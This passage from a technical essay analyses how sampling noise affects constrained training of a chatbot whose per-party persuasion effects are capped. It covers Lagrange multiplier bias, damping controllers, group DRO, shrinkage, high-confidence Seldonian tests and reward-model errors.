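If a cap binds and its multiplier stays well above zero, errors in both directions cancel, and the average shift over training equals the cap. Single rounds are still unreliable, because with 100 people per arm and a step size of 0.01, the typical error in one update is 0.028, almost as large as the 0.03 correction for a real three-point violation.

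Some methods also penalize the current violation directly. The penalty weight on the group is then max(0, λ_g + ρ(Δ̂_g − c_g)), with a fixed ρ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium bias and convergence in augmented primal-dual dynamics with sampled constraints*, show that noise biases this weight upwards and that smaller training steps do not remove the bias. In the plain update, by contrast, the step size multiplies the noise, so the bias shrinks with it. If the errors are normal, a group exactly at its cap that needs no penalty still gets an average penalty of

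ρσ / √(2π).

With ρ = 0.1 and 100 people per arm, this is 0.11. Quadrupling the sample only halves it.

They also construct a simple convex problem in which training settles at the wrong answer. The correct solution is exactly at the limit, with a multiplier of h, and each measurement is equally likely to be too high or too low by τ. With h = 1 and τ = 3, training settles one unit below the limit with a multiplier of 2, twice the correct value, and returns there after small disturbances. A developer would see a steady multiplier and a satisfied cap. The only warning would be the nonzero multiplier, since a cap with room to spare should have a multiplier of zero.

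### Smaller steps, averaging and damping

Halving the step size halves the bias in the plain update but doubles the time it takes to correct a real violation. In the running example, style 1 moves group A by eight points when the cap is five, and A's multiplier has to rise from zero to 0.3 to correct this. That takes 10 rounds with a step size of 0.01 and 100 rounds with 0.001. Each round needs its own survey, and A exceeds its cap throughout.

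Averaging estimates over several rounds is another option. If each new estimate gets a weight of 0.1 and the previous average gets 0.9, the standard error falls from 2.8 to 0.65 points, as long as the policy stays the same. But the information in the average is then about nine rounds old, and such delays lengthen the multiplier's swings.

Averaging also helps the plain update less than these figures suggest, because the multiplier already adds up past estimates. With or without averaging, an estimate that is five points too high eventually adds 5η to the multiplier. Averaging only spreads that addition over more rounds. It has a clearer benefit for methods that penalize the current violation, where Liu, Chen and colleagues prove that a running average removes the bias in the long run without more samples per round. Their proof requires fresh measurements of each new policy and covers only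 smooth convex problems, which excludes neural networks.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, damp the multiplier itself. Their update moves it only part of the way towards the current penalty weight:

λ_g ← (1 − b) λ_g + b max(0, λ_g + ρ(Δ̂_g − c_g)).

With b = 0.1, only a tenth of each round's error enters the stored multiplier. When a group is far below its cap, the second term is zero and the multiplier decays. Under a simpler update that counts only positive violations, the multiplier could never fall. In tests on resource allocation and fair ranking, the method kept multipliers steadier than standard updates did, with competitive results on the main objective.

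Methods from control engineering can reduce oscillation. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the multiplier as a controller. The ordinary update responds to the sum of past violations. The paper adds a term proportional to the current violation, which damps the swings, and another that responds to how fast the violation is changing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation as a serious problem with the simple multiplier update and cites newer controllers of this kind.

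This kind of damping can amplify noise. If the proportional term has a weight of 0.05, a standard error of 2.8 points makes the multiplier jump by about 0.14 from round to round. The rate-of-change term uses the difference between two estimates, which is noisier still. Li and colleagues' optimistic update has the same drawback. They note that large enough batches can make sampling errors in their policy updates arbitrarily small, which is practical when a model supplies the scores but expensive when people do.

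A cruder fix resets the multiplier to zero as soon as the group appears to be under its cap. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) warns that noisy estimates can make a violated constraint look satisfied. With 100 people per arm, a group one point over its cap would appear compliant in 36% of rounds, and each time the reset would erase a multiplier that is still needed.

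### The noisy minimum

Noise affects max-min objectives differently, because they depend on the lowest estimate. Suppose the true shift is 4 points in each of five groups, and each group has 200 people per arm, giving a standard error of 2. The lowest of the five estimates is then about 1.7 on average. Chance determines which group seems to need help, and that group changes from round to round. Even with 3,200 people per arm, the expected minimum would be only 3.4.

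Sampling error in the group estimates can lead a developer to choose the wrong policy. For example, a policy that moves all five groups 4 points has a higher minimum than one that moves four groups 10 points and the fifth 3 points. But if each group's estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the first policy's estimated minimum averages 1.7 and the second's averages 3.0, because only one of the second policy's groups is likely to have the lowest estimate.

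Group DRO reduces the effect of any single estimate by adjusting the group weights gradually, but the steps have to be small. In the running example, style 2 is the best choice only while A's weight is between 0.40 and 0.43. With a step size of 0.05 and 100 people per arm, the error from one round would push a weight in the middle of that range outside it about three times out of four. The model would then switch to style 1 or style 3 until later rounds corrected the weight. A KL penalty would make these switches less abrupt.

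Small samples can also make a group appear to exceed its cap when it has not. If each of the same five groups has a cap of five points and a true mean shift of four, at least one will appear to exceed its cap in 84% of rounds.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Shrinkage replaces each group's estimate with a compromise between that estimate and the average over all groups. The weight on the group's own estimate is

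w_g = t² / (t² + SE_g²),

where t is the standard deviation of the true shifts across groups and SE_g is the group's standard error. Multilevel models do this automatically and estimate t from the data. In the example with five groups, if the developer believed that true shifts differ by about one point, w would be 0.2, and the expected minimum would rise from 1.7 to 3.5, much closer to the true value of 4.

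However, the method works against the purpose of a per-group cap. If a small party truly moves 9 points, the average over all groups is 4, and the party has 50 people per arm, then w is about 0.06 and the compromise estimate averages 4.3, so the party would appear to be under a five-point cap. Shrinkage is strongest in small groups, so it is most likely to hide unusual reactions there.

A better version shrinks each group's estimate towards a prediction based on its members' starting attitudes, which explain much of the difference between parties in the persuasion experiments. It would still understate reactions that depend on party itself, such as distrust of a particular chatbot. With only two parties, the developer also has just one difference from which to estimate t, so the result depends heavily on their prior assumptions.

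### Caps on people outside the training sample

A policy can meet a cap among the people who supplied its training data and exceed it among everyone else. In Sagawa and colleagues' bird-photograph task, one model trained with group DRO was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on new pictures than on training pictures in the smallest group, and 1.0 point less accurate in the largest. They therefore add C / √n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the designer chooses. This gives small groups more weight in training, because good results on their training data are less reliable.

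For a max-min objective on attitudes, the equivalent is to subtract C / √n_g from each group's estimated shift. This counteracts overfitting but makes the problem of the noisy minimum worse, because small groups already produce the most extreme estimates. The theoretical bound in *BARACK* (2022) on a worst-group objective's extra loss on new data also depends on the smallest group. It shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people in that group, much as in Brodkey and colleagues' groupwise guarantee. If a country's smallest party has 5% of users instead of 40%, reaching the same bound takes eight times as many people overall.

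Choosing between policies creates a similar problem. If ten candidate policies all move a group 6 points and each is tested on 100 people per arm, the lowest of the ten estimates is about 1.6 on average. A developer who picked that policy and relied on the same data would believe it was far below a five-point cap. A fresh sample would give an unbiased estimate, but reserving people for it makes every estimate during training noisier. Splitting 200 people per arm in half raises the standard error from 2.0 to 2.8.

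### High-confidence caps

Seldonian algorithms build this check into training. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes early versions for digital marketing. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that performance reaches the minimum.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method splits the data in two and trains a candidate model on one part under a pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average harm score. It then uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average harm. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise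 it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the starting model. They report that the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

For a cap on attitude change, a 95% bound means that

Δ̂_g + 1.645 × SE_g ≤ c_g.

This is the same size adjustment with the sign reversed and C equal to about 47 points. The table shows what it allows under a five-point cap.

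| People per arm | Highest estimate allowed | Chance of passing if the true shift is 3 | Chance of passing if the true shift is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 17% | 10% |
| 400 | 2.7 | 41% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 72% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 4.3 | almost 100% | 80% |

With 100 people per arm, even a chatbot that persuades nobody would fail the test 45% of the time. If the test also had to rule out a shift of more than five points in the wrong direction, that chatbot would fail 90% of the time.

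The guarantee still holds with more groups, because a model that breaks any one cap has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But each added group makes it harder to approve a model that meets every cap. If five groups each truly move 3 points and each has 1,000 people per arm, the model would pass all five tests only about 20% of the time.

The margin also lowers the limit on how far the model can move small groups, merely because they are small. When all groups share one policy, this restricts the other groups too. If the model in the running example can also use a neutral style, and each group has 1,000 people per arm, the limits of 3.5 points allow a total effect of 3.5, compared with 4.3 under the plain caps. If B has only 100 people per arm, its limit of 0.35 points restricts style 1 to about 35% of conversations, and the total effect falls to 1.8. A's shift falls to 2.8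 points, although A has plenty of data.

The simplest remedy is to recruit equal numbers from every party regardless of its share of users, which raises screening costs but removes the difference in margins. A lower confidence level would also help. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) adds a term for the confidence level and sample size to the multiplier update, so the margin affects training from the start.

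*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a model that someone else trained. A company that bought its chatbot from another developer could still run the final test, but it would need another way to bring a failing model under the cap.

### Errors in the reward model

A reward model avoids much of this expense because it can predict the shift for any number of replies without surveying anyone. Averaging over many replies removes nearly all the sampling noise from the prediction but does not reduce the reward model's bias. An error of two points in one party's predicted average shift would be as large as the typical error of a survey with 200 people per arm.

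The bias can differ by group. A party with 5% of participants would have supplied only about 2,800 of the 56,283 conversations behind Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, so a similar model would have learned less about how that party's supporters react. Searches up to December 2026 found no study that measured this bias by party.

Optimization increases the damage because it favours replies that the reward model overrates. Suppose the system picks the best of 12 replies for each group. The replies' true effects have a standard deviation of one point in both groups. The reward model's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of one point for group A and two points for group B.

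| | Predicted gain over an average reply | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Group B | 3.6 | 0.7 |

B appears to have moved further than A but has actually moved less. A max-min objective based on these predictions would put its weight on the wrong group. A cap would restrain B too early, because B's predicted shift would reach the limit before its real shift did.

The error reverses when a group's weight in the reward is negative, which can happen when the cap is tight and the groups share a policy. Training then favours replies that move the group more than predicted. If the weights on A and B are −0.4 and 0.4, and the errors have a standard deviation of one point in both groups, the best of 12 replies moves A about 0.8 points further than predicted. A cap that appears to hold could therefore fail in the cases where it is hardest to meet. A KL penalty limits how strongly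 training selects for such errors.

High-confidence methods don't solve this if the test uses predicted scores. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues' guarantee concerns the harm score from their cost model, so it depends on that model's accuracy. Liu, Wu and colleagues train against the worst reward function within a chosen distance of the estimated one. A developer could allow a larger distance for groups with less data, but small groups would again face tighter limits because of their size.

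The direct remedy is to compare predictions with surveyed changes in each group and correct the difference. This still requires many interviews, because most of the variation between people is hard to predict. If the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with individuals' actual changes, the remaining errors would still have a standard deviation of 17 points. Showing that a group with a true shift of 4 points is under a 5-point cap would then take about 3,700 people per arm instead of 4,950.
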